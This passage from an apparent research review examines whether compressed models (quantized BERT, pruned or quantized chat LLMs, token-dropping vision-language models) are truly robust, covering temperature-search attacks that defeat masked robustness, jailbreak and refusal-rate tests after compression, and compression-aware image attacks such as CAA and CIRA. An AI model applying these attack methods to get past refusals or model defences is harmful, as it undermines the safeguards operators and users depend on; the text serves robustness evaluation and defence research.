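| 1 | 0.9975 | 0.0450 | 0.0042 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.000006 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Near 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers lie about 0.00000006 apart, and smaller differences disappear.

Raina and colleagues tested this on DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, using the MR reviews. They lowered the temperature until the model's average confidence in its predictions rose from 97.08% to 99.98%. They also made an underconfident version by raising the temperature until the two classes had almost equal scores. All versions classified 88.96% of the unaltered reviews correctly. The table gives their accuracy under attack.

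| Scores the attacker sees | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| Overconfident | 54.4% | 59.3% | 65.6% |
| Overconfident, recalibrated | 17.8% | 20.5% | 21.6% |
| Underconfident | 21.0% | 25.2% | 32.2% |
| Underconfident, recalibrated | 21.9% | 27.6% | 31.5% |
| Underconfident, with temperature search | 17.8% | 20.9% | 22.0% |

Accuracy under TextFooler tripled although the model's decisions were identical. Accuracy under a fourth attack, BAE, rose less, from 31.4% to 37.7%. Lowering the temperature of BERT itself raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 21.0% to 45.8%.

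They traced the failures to the order in which the attacker tries words. For each review, they compared TextFooler's word rankings on the ordinary and overconfident models. The average rank correlation was 0.29, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With two classes and exact arithmetic, the order should not change, because the score always rises with the logit gap. The loss of numerical precision for scores near 1 probably caused most of the reordering.

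Such overconfidence can also arise by accident. Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa with a published form of adversarial training that rescales every training gradient to the same length. The resulting model had an average confidence of 99.97% and kept 56.5% accuracy under TextFooler. After recalibration, its accuracy under the attack fell to 18.4%, about the same as a model with no adversarial training.

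### How the temperature search works

The simple form of recalibration uses labelled texts that the tester keeps out of the attack. The tester chooses the temperature that minimizes the average of −log *P*(correct label) over these texts, a measure that penalizes a model heavily for being confident and wrong. An overconfident model gets a temperature above 1, which spreads its scores out again.

This worked well on overconfident models but not on the underconfident one. Raina and colleagues therefore also searched for the temperature that helps the attacker most:

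1. The tester picks a temperature, rescales the logits and runs a quick attack, such as DeepWordBug, on the separate texts.
2. The tester records the share of texts that the model still classifies correctly.
3. The tester repeats this at other temperatures. Accuracy under attack tends to fall and then rise again as the temperature changes, so each result narrows the range that can contain the lowest point.
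4. The tester runs the full attack with the best temperature and feeds the adversarial examples it finds to the unmodified model.

The last step ensures that only errors by the real model count. The search needs many more queries than simple recalibration, and a commercial service might notice and block them. A tester who owns the model doesn't have this problem and can read the logits directly.

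Transferred examples were weaker than a direct attack on the recalibrated model. Raina and colleagues built TextFooler examples on the ordinary DeBERTa and tested them on the accidentally overconfident one, which kept 52.5% accuracy. Its accuracy under the recalibrated direct attack was 18.4%.

Some gains survive recalibration, but those that Raina and colleagues found were smaller than the quantized BERT's. Training DeBERTa at a temperature of 200 raised its accuracy under TextFooler by about 5 to 12 points, depending on what other training they combined it with. Xu and colleagues' quantized BERT gained 32 points without any training, though on a different task.

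Raina and colleagues did not test quantized models, so their experiments show how a robustness gain like quantized BERT's can be false, but they do not show that BERT's gain was false.

### Did quantization distort BERT's scores?

Some evidence links the apparent robustness to changes in the model's scores. Xu and colleagues measured how closely each compressed model's scores matched the original's, on a scale where 100 means identical. Post-training quantization had a similarity of 80.8, the lowest of all the methods in their main comparison. Quantization-aware training reached 88.2, and distilling the quantized model raised its similarity to 93.9. The model quantized after training, whose scores had changed most, was also the one that looked robust, and both the change in scores and the apparent robustness shrank with training.

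*Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) similarly found that post-training quantization generally left models that match images with text with an unsuitable logit scale. These models needed quantization-aware training to keep their confidence well calibrated. If rounding also left BERT with an unsuitable logit scale, that would explain why further training removed its apparent robustness.

But changed scores alone don't make a model robust. The six-layer BERT had a similarity of 82.5 before any rounding, almost as low as the quantized model's, and kept only 8.3% accuracy under attack. The similarity measure also doesn't show whether the scores moved towards 1 or away from it, and the direction matters. Raina and colleagues found that overconfidence added 37 points under TextFooler, while extreme underconfidence added three. Proskurina and colleagues found that 4-bit quantization lowered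 language models' confidence in the true label. If 8-bit rounding did the same to BERT, the resulting miscalibration would explain little of the gain.

Rounding could also mislead the attacker without making the model overconfident. Neshaei and colleagues used *dynamic* quantization, which recomputes the size of the rounding step for every input from the range of values inside the model. Deleting one word can change that range and so alter the rounding for all the other words. The resulting noise could hide the effect of the deletion. Changing the temperature would not remove this noise, because temperature only rescales logits that the noise has already affected.

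### Attacks on other quantized models

No study seems to have recalibrated a quantized BERT and attacked it again. The closest experiment, in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2020), used convolutional image networks trained with weights of only −1 and 1. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with such weights kept 26.98% accuracy under projected gradient descent, while the full-precision network kept none. Adversarial examples transferred from the full-precision network lowered accuracy more than the white-box attack did, which is a sign of gradient masking.

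Only the network's weights were binary, so its output was not a staircase. Its gradient vanished instead because one of the gradient's factors, the difference between the model's scores and the correct answer, is zero when the correct class has a score of exactly 1. When Gupta and Ajanthan multiplied the logits by a constant, chosen partly to keep that score below 1, and ran the same attack again, accuracy fell from 26.98% to 0%.

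In Gupta and Ajanthan's tests, a network with binary weights and activations kept 21.45% accuracy under Square Attack but at most 0.04% under the rescaled white-box attack. A tester using only Square Attack would have overestimated its robustness. These results are limited evidence about BERT, because 8-bit rounding is much milder than binary weights, and they found no masking in ImageNet networks that kept their first and last layers at full precision.

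For Transformers, the best direct evidence comes from models that read program code. *Model Compression vs. Adversarial Robustness* (Awal, Rochan and Roy, 2025) rounded the weights of CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART to 8-bit formats after training, then tested the models with four black-box attacks. The attacks rename variables and other identifiers without changing what the program does, so the correct answer stays the same. Across three tasks, the quantized model had a lower attack success rate than the original in only 22% of 36 comparisons.

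Post-training quantization therefore doesn't always make a Transformer look robust, even when the model's scores guide the attack. The effect may not have appeared in these models because they lost less accuracy. Awal and colleagues kept only quantized versions within 5% of the original's accuracy, and CodeBERT lost almost none on the two classification tasks. The researchers also used different software and a different kind of input, and they did not recalibrate the models.

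*On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* reports the opposite for image networks, where quantization made adversarial examples harder to generate. That result has the same uncertainty as the BERT result.

### An experiment that could settle it

The models are small and the attacks are public, so a research group could test all three explanations on the same BERT:

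1. Fine-tune BERT-base on MultiNLI and SST-2, and make three 8-bit versions: one rounded after training, one fine-tuned after rounding, and one with quantization-aware training.
2. Run TextFooler directly on every version, save the examples, and try each set on all the other versions.
3. Record the logits at full precision, and compare each version's ranking of the words with the original's.
4. Search for the best temperature separately for every version, including the original, and repeat the attacks.
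5. Run a hard-label attack, which ignores the scores altogether.
6. On short texts, try every allowed swap of one or two words.

The last step avoids the search problem by testing every swap of one or two words. If a sentence has ten replaceable words with five substitutes each, there are 50 single swaps and 1,125 double swaps, so 1,175 queries cover them all. The tester can then compare how many sentences have at least one swap that fools the original model with how many have one that fools the quantized version. Neither count depends on confidence scores, word rankings or examples taken from attacks on another model.

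If the rounded model were more robust only to examples made against the original model, the cause would be that those examples transfer poorly. If it resisted TextFooler directly but its accuracy fell to about 8% after the temperature search, the cause would be misleading scores. If it survived the temperature search but failed under the hard-label attack, noise from rounding would be the more likely cause. If far fewer sentences had a harmful swap after rounding, the improvement would be real for changes of that size, and something like the regularization Xu and colleagues proposed would become much more plausible.

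## Are compressed large language models more easily misled by adversarial text?

Compression makes some large language models easier to mislead and others harder, and two 4-bit versions of the same model can behave differently. Much of the confusion comes from mixing two kinds of failure. Adversarial text can make a model give a wrong answer, such as the wrong sentiment for a film review, or comply with a harmful request that it would normally refuse. Papers often report both under "trustworthiness", although compression can affect them differently.

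### Scoring free text

BERT picks from a fixed list of labels, so a tester can check its output automatically. A large language model writes free text, so when a task has a correct answer, a simple program searches the reply for a label. For harmful requests, a judge, usually another language model, decides whether the tested model complied.

The same change in behaviour can lower a model's score on one test and raise it on another. *Evaluating Quantized Large Language Models* (2024) reports that LLaMA2-7B scored slightly lower on moral questions after quantization because it stopped answering some sensitive ones. That change might have raised its score on a test of refusals.

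Judges also make mistakes. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared a judge with human labels on three chat models of three to four billion parameters. For Qwen2.5-3B, the judge labelled 21.1% of replies as containing harmful content, while human labellers put the figure at 38.3%. Many of the disputed replies were cut off by a length limit just as the model began to comply.

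Chat models usually draw each token at random from a set of likely ones, so the same prompt can produce a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. Kaya avoided this by always taking the most likely token, and reruns of the same model then gave identical text. The 8-bit versions predicted reference text almost exactly as well as the originals, but they still wrote different replies to most prompts. The judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the changes went both ways and the overall rates barely changed. If a compressed model fails a few prompts that the original passed, that is therefore weak evidence that compression harmed it.

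### Wrong answers on adversarial task sets

Most tests of whether adversarial text causes wrong answers use AdvGLUE, a set of altered inputs from the GLUE language tasks, or its extension, AdvGLUE++. *aiXamine* (2025), a testing service, uses 576 AdvGLUE prompts and lists their sources, which include word substitution, changes to sentence structure and sentences that people wrote to fool models. These tests use fixed texts and don't search for new ones that fool the compressed model.

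*Decoding Compressed Trust*, by Hong and colleagues, was an early comparison of this kind in 2024. According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), it found that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or even improved trustworthiness compared with coarser compression. *LLMCBench* (2024) combined robustness and truthfulness into one score:

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(r_{rob}^2 + r_{tru}^2\right)}$$

Each *r* is the compressed model's accuracy divided by the original's. The combined score can hide a large loss of robustness. For example, a model that lost 30% of its accuracy on robustness tasks and gained 30% on truthfulness would score 1.04, slightly better than the original.

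In *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reported robustness separately, as an average over AdvGLUE, noisy instructions and tests with unfamiliar kinds of input. They used two common post-training quantization methods, GPTQ and AWQ. GPTQ rounds weights in blocks and adjusts other weights to offset the error. AWQ rescales the weights that matter most for the model's activations, so that rounding damages them less. Both run a sample of *calibration* text through the model to identify which errors matter.

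| Model | Original | 4-bit AWQ | 4-bit GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 62.42% | 53.34% | 62.17% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 59.43% | 54.17% | 56.19% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 69.38% | 68.64% | 67.34% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.42% | 58.80% | 67.21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.05% | 67.68% | 68.09% |

GPTQ did little damage, and going down to three bits lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by only another 0.3 points. Pruning did more damage. Lin and colleagues made 18 pruned versions of three models with seven to eight billion parameters, and all 18 scored below their originals. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 71.62% to about 61% when any of its weights could be set to zero. When two of every four neighbouring weights had to be zero, a pattern that some chips can exploit, it fell to 56.76% with one pruning method and 47.27% with another. The score doesn't account for accuracy on unaltered texts, so part of the drop may be a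 general loss of ability.

*Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite ranking of the two quantization methods. On AdvGLUE++, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat kept its accuracy at four and three bits with AWQ but lost more than 10% with GPTQ. At eight bits, both methods stayed close to the original. The test counted refusals and unreadable answers as errors, and the low-bit GPTQ versions often gave contradictory labels, so some of the loss may come from unclear answers rather than from the model being fooled. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so the results don't show that either method is generally safer.

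Results for code-generation models conflict too. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) reports that models of one to three billion parameters generally became more robust after quantization, while some larger ones, such as LLaMA-8B, became less robust. By contrast, Lin and colleagues' smallest models were among those that AWQ harmed most. One possible reason is that when a small model solves few problems to begin with, an attack can't lower its score much.

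### How a failing model can look robust

Low-rank factorization gives the clearest example. In *Decomposed Trust*, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) used it to compress LLaMA-2-13B and Qwen-2.5-7B, then measured how many points of accuracy each version lost between GLUE and AdvGLUE++. The percentages in the first column show the share of each matrix's total singular values that they kept. In QQP, the task is to judge whether two questions mean the same thing.

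| Model | SST-2 | QQP | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B, original | 18.78 | 37.51 | 6.80 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, 50% kept | 19.62 | 9.94 | −3.24 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, 30% kept | −3.53 | 1.64 | 13.40 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, original | 21.9 | 63.4 | 23.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 50% kept | 0.015 | 0.020 | 2.33 |

Accuracy drops alone can't establish Asante and colleagues' conclusion that this kind of compression generally improves robustness. Suppose an original model falls from 90% to 60% under attack, while a compressed one that guesses between two answers falls from 50% to 49%. The compressed model has the smaller drop but gets more answers wrong both with and without the attack. The compressed Qwen's drop of 0.02 points on QQP, compared with 63.4 for the original, would be expected if its answers hardly depended on the text.

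Their ethics test, in which the model judges whether an action is wrong or not wrong, makes this explanation more likely. Without examples in the prompt, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy fell from 52.92% to 12.84% when compression kept half the singular-value total, and to 5.01% when it kept 30%. Those scores are far below what guessing should give, so the compressed models seem to have struggled with the task or its answer format.

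Asante and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the apparent gain. Removing small singular values lowers the condition number, the ratio of the largest remaining value to the smallest. If the singular values are 10, 5 and 1, removing the 1 lowers the ratio from 10 to 2. But, as with pruning, the worst-case amplification stays the same, here at 10. The lower ratio also excludes the deleted direction, whose singular value is now zero.

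The same confusion affects tests of refusals. Asante and colleagues asked models to reveal private details from earlier in a conversation. Plain factorization that kept half the singular-value total raised LLaMA-2-13B's leakage from 5.67% to 56.58% when the prompt contained no examples. When it included examples of a model disclosing such details, leakage fell slightly, from 33.53% to 29.47%. They attribute the fall to the compressed model's weaker ability to follow examples. A tester who used only the second kind of prompt might have concluded that compression improved privacy.

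### Does compression weaken refusals?

Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, found that moderate pruning made some models refuse more. They removed 10%, 20% or 30% of the weights in the attention layers of three seven-billion-parameter chat models and tested them on 2,250 fixed prompts. LLaMA-2 Chat's refusals rose by an average of 8.5%. Its best result was at 20% sparsity, but at 30% it refused less than the unpruned model. Vicuna's refusals rose moderately, and Mistral's hardly changed.

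Lost ability is unlikely to explain this result. Hasan and colleagues counted irrelevant and incorrect answers as successful attacks, so a model couldn't score well by attempting the task and failing. At 20% sparsity, LLaMA-2 Chat also lost less than one point on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

Later tests of quantization found safety losses, some very large. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) covers 11 models quantized to 4 bits with AWQ or GPTQ. Refusal rates fell by about 12 to 68 points in seven of them, while their text quality held up. The largest drop, 68.18 points, was in a GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B whose main quality score rose, so a developer who checked only text quality would have approved the model.

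*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) found smaller changes in Qwen3-4B. The model complied with 14.67% of harmful requests at full precision, 13.33% at eight bits, 11.00% with AWQ and 19.00% with a simpler 4-bit method. The increase with the simpler method was 13 prompts out of 300, which could be chance.

The share of replies judged compliant from their smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, rose from 56.67% to 77.56% after compression with the simpler 4-bit method. But a separate check marked 42% of the compressed model's replies as incoherent because they were so repetitive, compared with 3.11% for the original. Since 77.56% and 42% add up to more than 100%, at least 19.6% of the replies were both repetitive and judged compliant. Incapacity can therefore also make a model look more dangerous than it is, if the judge misclassifies incoherent text as compliant.

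Kaya's results were mixed. On 400 jailbreak prompts, written to get around a model's refusals, Llama-3.2-3B complied 45.0% of the time at full precision and 34.8% at four bits. Its refusals of harmless requests written in a similar style also rose by 5.7 percentage points, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. Qwen2.5-3B showed no significant change on these prompts. In a different test, of whether a model continues a reply that has already begun to comply, its harmful replies rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. The increase estimated from human labels was larger, at 19.4 points, but much less certain.

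### Fixed prompts and adaptive search

A fixed set of prompts measures only whether those particular texts work, but an attacker can keep trying new ones. If each new wording had an independent 10% chance of success, the measured success rate would be 10% in a test with one wording per request, but an attacker with 20 attempts would succeed about 88% of the time. A fixed set can also make a comparison between the original and compressed models misleading, as a transfer attack can, because compression may change which wordings work.

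Hasan and colleagues' results show that a model can refuse nearly all fixed harmful prompts and still be vulnerable to an automated search. The original LLaMA-2 Chat refused 5,699 of 5,720 fixed prompts (99.6%) built from a public list of harmful requests. An automated search, run separately against each model, succeeded on four of the first ten requests from the same list. At 20% sparsity, the model refused 5,706 of the fixed prompts, but the search again succeeded on four of ten requests.

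The search failed on all ten requests at 30% sparsity, which Hasan and colleagues call a significant improvement. Ten requests are too few to support this. By an exact test, chance alone would produce a difference as large as zero successes against four about 9% of the time. The search also succeeded on four of ten requests again at 40% sparsity.

Agnihotri and colleagues searched for wording that would make the 4-bit Qwen3-4B comply while the original refused. On 426 new requests, the wording raised the 4-bit model's compliance only from 44.13% to 46.24% and lowered the original's from 35.92% to 32.63%, according to a judge that assessed the content of the replies. A simpler judge that looked only for refusal phrases put the 4-bit model's compliance at 80.05%, apparently because many replies sounded willing but didn't provide the requested content. The wording therefore widened the difference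 between the models, but by much less than the simpler judge's results suggested.

A search for adversarial text can also be too weak to reveal a model's vulnerabilities. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested several defences for uncompressed models. The robustness of most non-random defences fell to almost 0% once the search took the whole defended system into account.

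### Bit width, method or calibration text?

Quantizing to eight bits usually changed little, but below that, bit width predicts the result poorly. The table shows the changes in compliance that Kaya reported for different 4-bit formats, in percentage points. The Qwen column comes from the test with replies that had already begun to comply, and the Llama column comes from the jailbreak prompts. Bits per weight include the stored scaling factors.

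| Format | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding, one scale per 64 weights | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | unusable model | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Plain rounding with one scale per 32 weights also uses 5.00 bits, but it raised Qwen's harmful replies by 4.1 points. Q4_K_M, a common format for running models on personal computers, caused no significant change. The method matters, but no method was consistently safest. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* lists AWQ and GPTQ versions of Llama-3.2-3B among its failures, whereas Kaya found no significant change with AWQ and fewer harmful replies with GPTQ. The two studies used different prompts and separately made versions of the model.

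Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, expect compression to weaken refusals in general. They argue that pruning removes the weights behind refusals because those weights contribute little to ordinary text, and that rounding errors build up from layer to layer and amplify adversarial changes. Hasan and colleagues' gain at 20% sparsity doesn't fit the first argument well. That gain doesn't necessarily conflict with the losses Lin and colleagues found, because they measured wrong answers rather than refusals and, in the patterned versions, removed half the weights.

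Kaya tested whether the size of the rounding errors alone explains the changes. If a weight of 0.537 rounds to 0.5, the error is −0.037. Kaya made versions of each model with the same errors shuffled among neighbouring weights or replaced by random noise of equal size. The six random versions changed compliance by an average of only +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama. Reversing the sign of every real error, so that 0.537 became 0.574, moved the estimates in the opposite direction from ordinary rounding. Doubling the errors made the original changes larger. The pattern of errors therefore seems to matter more than their size, although for Llama the three shuffled versions averaged almost half the real change.

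Calibration text could affect this pattern, since it influences how AWQ and GPTQ round weights and can also influence pruning. The pruning method Hasan and colleagues used scores each weight by its size times the size of its inputs, so different calibration texts can lead it to remove different weights. Lin and colleagues calibrated everything on the same Wikipedia text, and no study seems to have varied the calibration text alone while measuring robustness or refusals. Calibration text can't be the whole explanation, because plain rounding uses none and still moved Kaya's two models in opposite directions.

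## What changes when a model discards image tokens while it runs?

A model that drops image tokens does so for every input, whereas pruning and quantization change a model once, before anyone uses it. The input affects which tokens the model drops, so an attacker who controls the image can influence the compression itself. The DeiT classifiers that Parekh and colleagues tested in 2022 already chose which tokens to drop based on the input. Newer research concerns vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures.

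### How a model chooses which tokens to keep

In a vision-language model, a vision encoder turns patches of the picture into tokens, and a language model processes them together with the words of the question. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that many researchers use for tests, makes 576 tokens from each picture. Image tokens often make up about 80% of the input, according to *Less Is More — Until It Breaks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Discarding them therefore saves much of the computation, and the model doesn't need to be retrained.

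Most methods rank the tokens by attention. In the common version, the score of image token *j* is

$$s_j = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} a_{i,j}$$

where *a*<sub>i,j</sub> is the attention that text token *i* pays to image token *j*, and *R* is the set of text tokens used for the ranking. The model keeps the top share and removes the rest from all later layers. FastV does this once, early in the language model, and uses only the last text token. PDrop repeats the step at several depths. VisionZip ranks the tokens in the vision encoder, without using the question, and merges the leftovers into a few combined tokens.

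Suppose a model is asked whether the traffic light in a street scene is red, and it keeps three of the scene's six image tokens. The scores in this example are invented.

| Token | Score, original picture | Score, slightly altered picture |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Road | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Traffic light | 0.170 | 0.166 |
| Shop sign | 0.165 | 0.169 |
| Tree | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Sky | 0.045 | 0.045 |

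The compressed model keeps the traffic light's token in the original picture, but keeps the shop sign's token instead in the altered one. A model that keeps all six tokens gives the light 0.166 of its attention instead of 0.170, which should hardly matter, but the compressed model can no longer use the light's token at all. The same small shift between the car and the road would not change which tokens are kept, because both stay well above the cut-off.

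### Noise can be enough to change the ranking

Zhang and colleagues first tested this with random noise. They used POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, and dropped image tokens at the language model's second layer. The fewer tokens the models kept, the more accuracy they lost to the noise. The noise lowered LLaVA's accuracy from 97.75% to 95.50% when it kept all its tokens, and from 88.42% to 79.10% when FastV kept 20% of them.

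The pattern doesn't hold in every test. On TextVQA, whose questions are about text in images, noise lowered LLaVA's score by 13.4 points when the model kept all its image tokens and by 11.0 points with FastV. With SparseVLM, another compression method, noise lowered LLaVA's POPE score slightly less than it did without compression.

To find out why accuracy fell on POPE, Zhang and colleagues gave the model noisy images but made it keep the tokens it would have kept for the clean ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy. The noise had caused most of the loss by changing which tokens the model kept, while leaving the tokens' content largely usable.

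### An attack on the ranking

The compression-aware attack (CAA) of Zhang and colleagues deliberately causes the ranking errors that noise causes by accident. The attacker alters only patches that the model ranks as unimportant, raising their rank until they displace the important ones. If the model keeps all its tokens, the altered patches draw attention away from the important tokens in the early layers, but later layers can still return to them. Compression discards the important tokens, so later layers cannot recover them.

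Zhang and colleagues measured the result by the difference between the shares of accuracy that the two versions keep:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{full-token accuracy, attacked}}{\text{full-token accuracy, clean}} - \frac{\text{compressed accuracy, attacked}}{\text{compressed accuracy, clean}}$$

The table shows LLaVA's results on POPE with FastV. Its accuracy on clean pictures with all tokens was 97.75%.

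| Tokens kept | Compressed, clean | Compressed, attacked | All tokens, attacked | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.18% | 60.49% | 90.03% | 28.6 |
| 40% | 94.04% | 56.18% | 91.02% | 33.4 |
| 30% | 91.64% | 47.59% | 92.28% | 42.5 |
| 20% | 88.42% | 36.33% | 91.96% | 53.0 |
| 10% | 73.95% | 15.93% | 96.46% | 77.1 |

Across three models, three datasets and several compression methods, the gap averaged 47.61 points. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with 2.36 points for baseline attacks, but that figure comes from random noise alone. They also ran standard gradient attacks, built on the uncompressed model, which usually caused large accuracy losses in both the compressed and uncompressed versions. On POPE, one cut LLaVA's accuracy to 12.10% with all its tokens and 12.74% with FastV. The gap was close to zero because the attack left even the uncompressed model with little accuracy.

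CAA's test conditions also favor the attacker, who knows the model's weights, the layer where it drops tokens and the share of tokens it keeps. The attacker also gets a perturbation limit of 32/255, which is four times the usual one.

Ordinary attacks can even make compression look like a defence. Under the gradient attack, another model, Qwen2.5-VL, had 20.51% accuracy on MME, a broad set of yes-or-no questions about pictures, when it kept all its tokens, and 32.69% when it used FastV. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models under Visual Token Compression*, explain how this can happen. The attacker spreads the damage over all the tokens, and the compressed model discards many of them, so part of the attack is wasted. Such a test measures how well an attack designed for the full model transfers to the compressed one. Their attack,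 CAGE, concentrates the damage on tokens likely to survive, and it consistently left compressed models with lower accuracy than the earlier attack did.

### Attacks without access to the model

CAA also has a transfer version, for an attacker who knows neither the target's weights nor its compression settings. The attacker builds the attack on a surrogate model and designs it to work across a range of plausible settings. Models differ in which parts of a picture they rank as unimportant, so the attacker adds a border that all of them rank as unimportant, then alters it so that its tokens rank above the picture's own.

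The gap averaged 29.97 points. The uncompressed targets kept 81% to 89% of their accuracy, so the failures were less specific to compression than in the white-box version. The border makes up about 30% of the patches, and the attacker may change its colours by any amount, so these pictures are not adversarial examples in the usual sense.

*Less Is More — Until It Breaks* also covers two decision-based attacks, HopSkipJump and RayS. With 600 queries and a limit of 32/255 on the size of the change to the image, the gaps were 5 to 10 points on POPE and about zero or less on TextVQA. The border attack produced gaps of 31 to 43 points in the same comparison, but it had no comparable limit.

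The compressed models kept between 67% and 98% of their accuracy under these two attacks. The proposed explanation for the attacks' weak results is that each query can change which tokens the model keeps, which shifts the decision boundary the attacker is trying to find. The small query budget probably contributed too.

If the number of tokens a model keeps depends on the picture, an attacker may also want to slow the model down rather than cause errors. A picture altered so that the model keeps nearly every token would bring back the computation that compression was meant to save.

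### Counting the failures that compression adds

In *Still There, No Longer Seen*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran every attacked picture through the model twice, with and without compression, because average accuracies don't show whether compression caused a particular error. They call a failure compression-specific if the model answers the attacked input correctly with all its tokens but wrongly after compression.

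Let *S*<sub>K</sub> be the inputs that both versions answered correctly before the attack, where the compressed version keeps *K* tokens. Let *F*<sub>K</sub> be those inputs in *S*<sub>K</sub> that become compression-specific failures. The rate is

$$\text{CSFR}_K = \frac{|F_K|}{|S_K|}$$

In an invented test with 100 pictures, the full model answers 85 correctly before the attack, and the compressed version also answers 75 of those correctly. The attack then has this effect on the 75:

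| | Compressed version right | Compressed version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right with all tokens | 55 | 12 |
| Wrong with all tokens | 3 | 5 |

On 12 of the 75 pictures (16%), the full model is right and the compressed one is wrong. Comparing plain accuracy would understate the problem. The full model is right on 67 pictures and the compressed one on 58, a difference of nine, because on three other pictures only the compressed model is right.

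The full-token attack success rate has a different denominator, all 85 pictures that the full model initially answered correctly, so subtracting one rate from the other makes no sense.

Li and colleagues built an attack, CIRA, to cause this kind of failure. It reverses the ranking of the image tokens while keeping the content of the displaced tokens close to the original. They tested it on LLaVA-1.5 with three datasets, four compression methods and four token budgets, and reused each altered picture for every method and budget. Each pixel could change by at most 4/255. The mean rate of compression-specific failure was 20.35%, while the attack's success rate with all tokens kept was 6.92%. The compression-specific failure rate rose from 12.04% with 192 tokens to 28.78% with 32.

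CIRA is only partly black-box, because the attacker needs the weights of the vision encoder. The attacker doesn't need access to the language model or knowledge of the question, the compression method or the exact number of tokens kept. This is realistic when a product uses a public encoder, as LLaVA does with CLIP.

Removing the part of CIRA that changes the ranking cut the failure rate on VisionZip from 18.22% to 3.68%. Removing the part that protects the displaced tokens barely changed the failure rate (17.04%) but raised full-token attack success from 6.92% to 23.10%. Both parts therefore work roughly as Li and colleagues intended.

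They also tested directly whether the choice of tokens causes the errors. They took failures produced by an ordinary attack on the encoder and, without changing the image, swapped 7.5% of the individually kept tokens for discarded ones. The model recovered in 42.0% of cases when they used the correct answer to pick the most helpful swap, and in 17.4% when they swapped the same number of tokens at random. The choice of tokens matters, but the random result also shows that many of these failures were fragile.

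### How much damage do these attacks do?

The size of the effect depends heavily on the test. Li and colleagues reran CAA on LLaVA with a perturbation limit of 4/255 instead of 32/255, and its rate of compression-specific failure was only 3.24%. The large gaps reported for CAA on LLaVA may therefore depend on the larger limit. CAA did much better at 4/255 on newer models. With Qwen3-VL on TextVQA under VisionZip, its rate was 41.48%, compared with 49.72% for CIRA. But that setting is extreme, since compression alone cut accuracy on clean images from 88.6% to about 41%.

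An attacker who only wants to cause errors has better options than CIRA. Averaged over three models and three datasets, CIRA lowered accuracy by 9.6 points with compression and 5.4 points without it. Ordinary attacks on the encoder turned about half of LLaVA's correct full-token answers into errors. Attacks like CIRA are dangerous because a company could check a suspicious picture on the full model, get the right answer and still deploy a compressed version that fails on it.

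A similar attack in *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) preserved 96.3% of LLaVA's full-token accuracy with a perturbation limit of 2/255. Of the images that the full model still handled correctly, and that compression alone did not cause to fail, 22.1% failed after compression. The two papers share five authors, so this is not an independent replication. Yan and colleagues also filled the discarded positions with copies of the surviving tokens, which ordinary token dropping does not do.

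The two papers use different denominators, which changes which attack scores higher. Yan and colleagues leave out pictures that the attack already broke with all tokens present. In the invented test above, their rate would be 12/67, or 17.9%, instead of 16%. The difference is small there but large for an attack that breaks many pictures even without compression. By their measure, CAGE scored 43.1%, about twice their own attack's rate, although it preserved only 36.6% of the full model's accuracy. By the measure of Li and colleagues, CAGE scored 5.92%, far below CIRA, because most of the pictures it broke were already broken before compression.

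### Can a steadier ranking prevent the failures?

If small changes disturb the ranking, averaging several rankings might make it more stable. Li and colleagues made three copies of each picture, shifted by seven pixels in different directions, and ranked the tokens in all four versions. The model then kept the tokens with the best average rank. When it kept 32 tokens, 88.0% of the tokens that CIRA had pushed into the kept set ranked high enough to be kept in only one of the four versions.

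This defence reduced VisionZip's average failure rate from 18.22% to 3.39% and changed its average accuracy on clean pictures by at most about half a percentage point. The encoder has to process four pictures instead of one, which offsets some of the computation saved by discarding tokens.

The defence was much less effective against an attacker who knew about it. When the attacker optimized a single altered picture over all four versions, the failure rate rose to 12.70%. The same attacker reached 17.04% without the defence, so averaging the rankings prevented only about a quarter of the failures. Testing only the first attack would have suggested that it prevented about four fifths.

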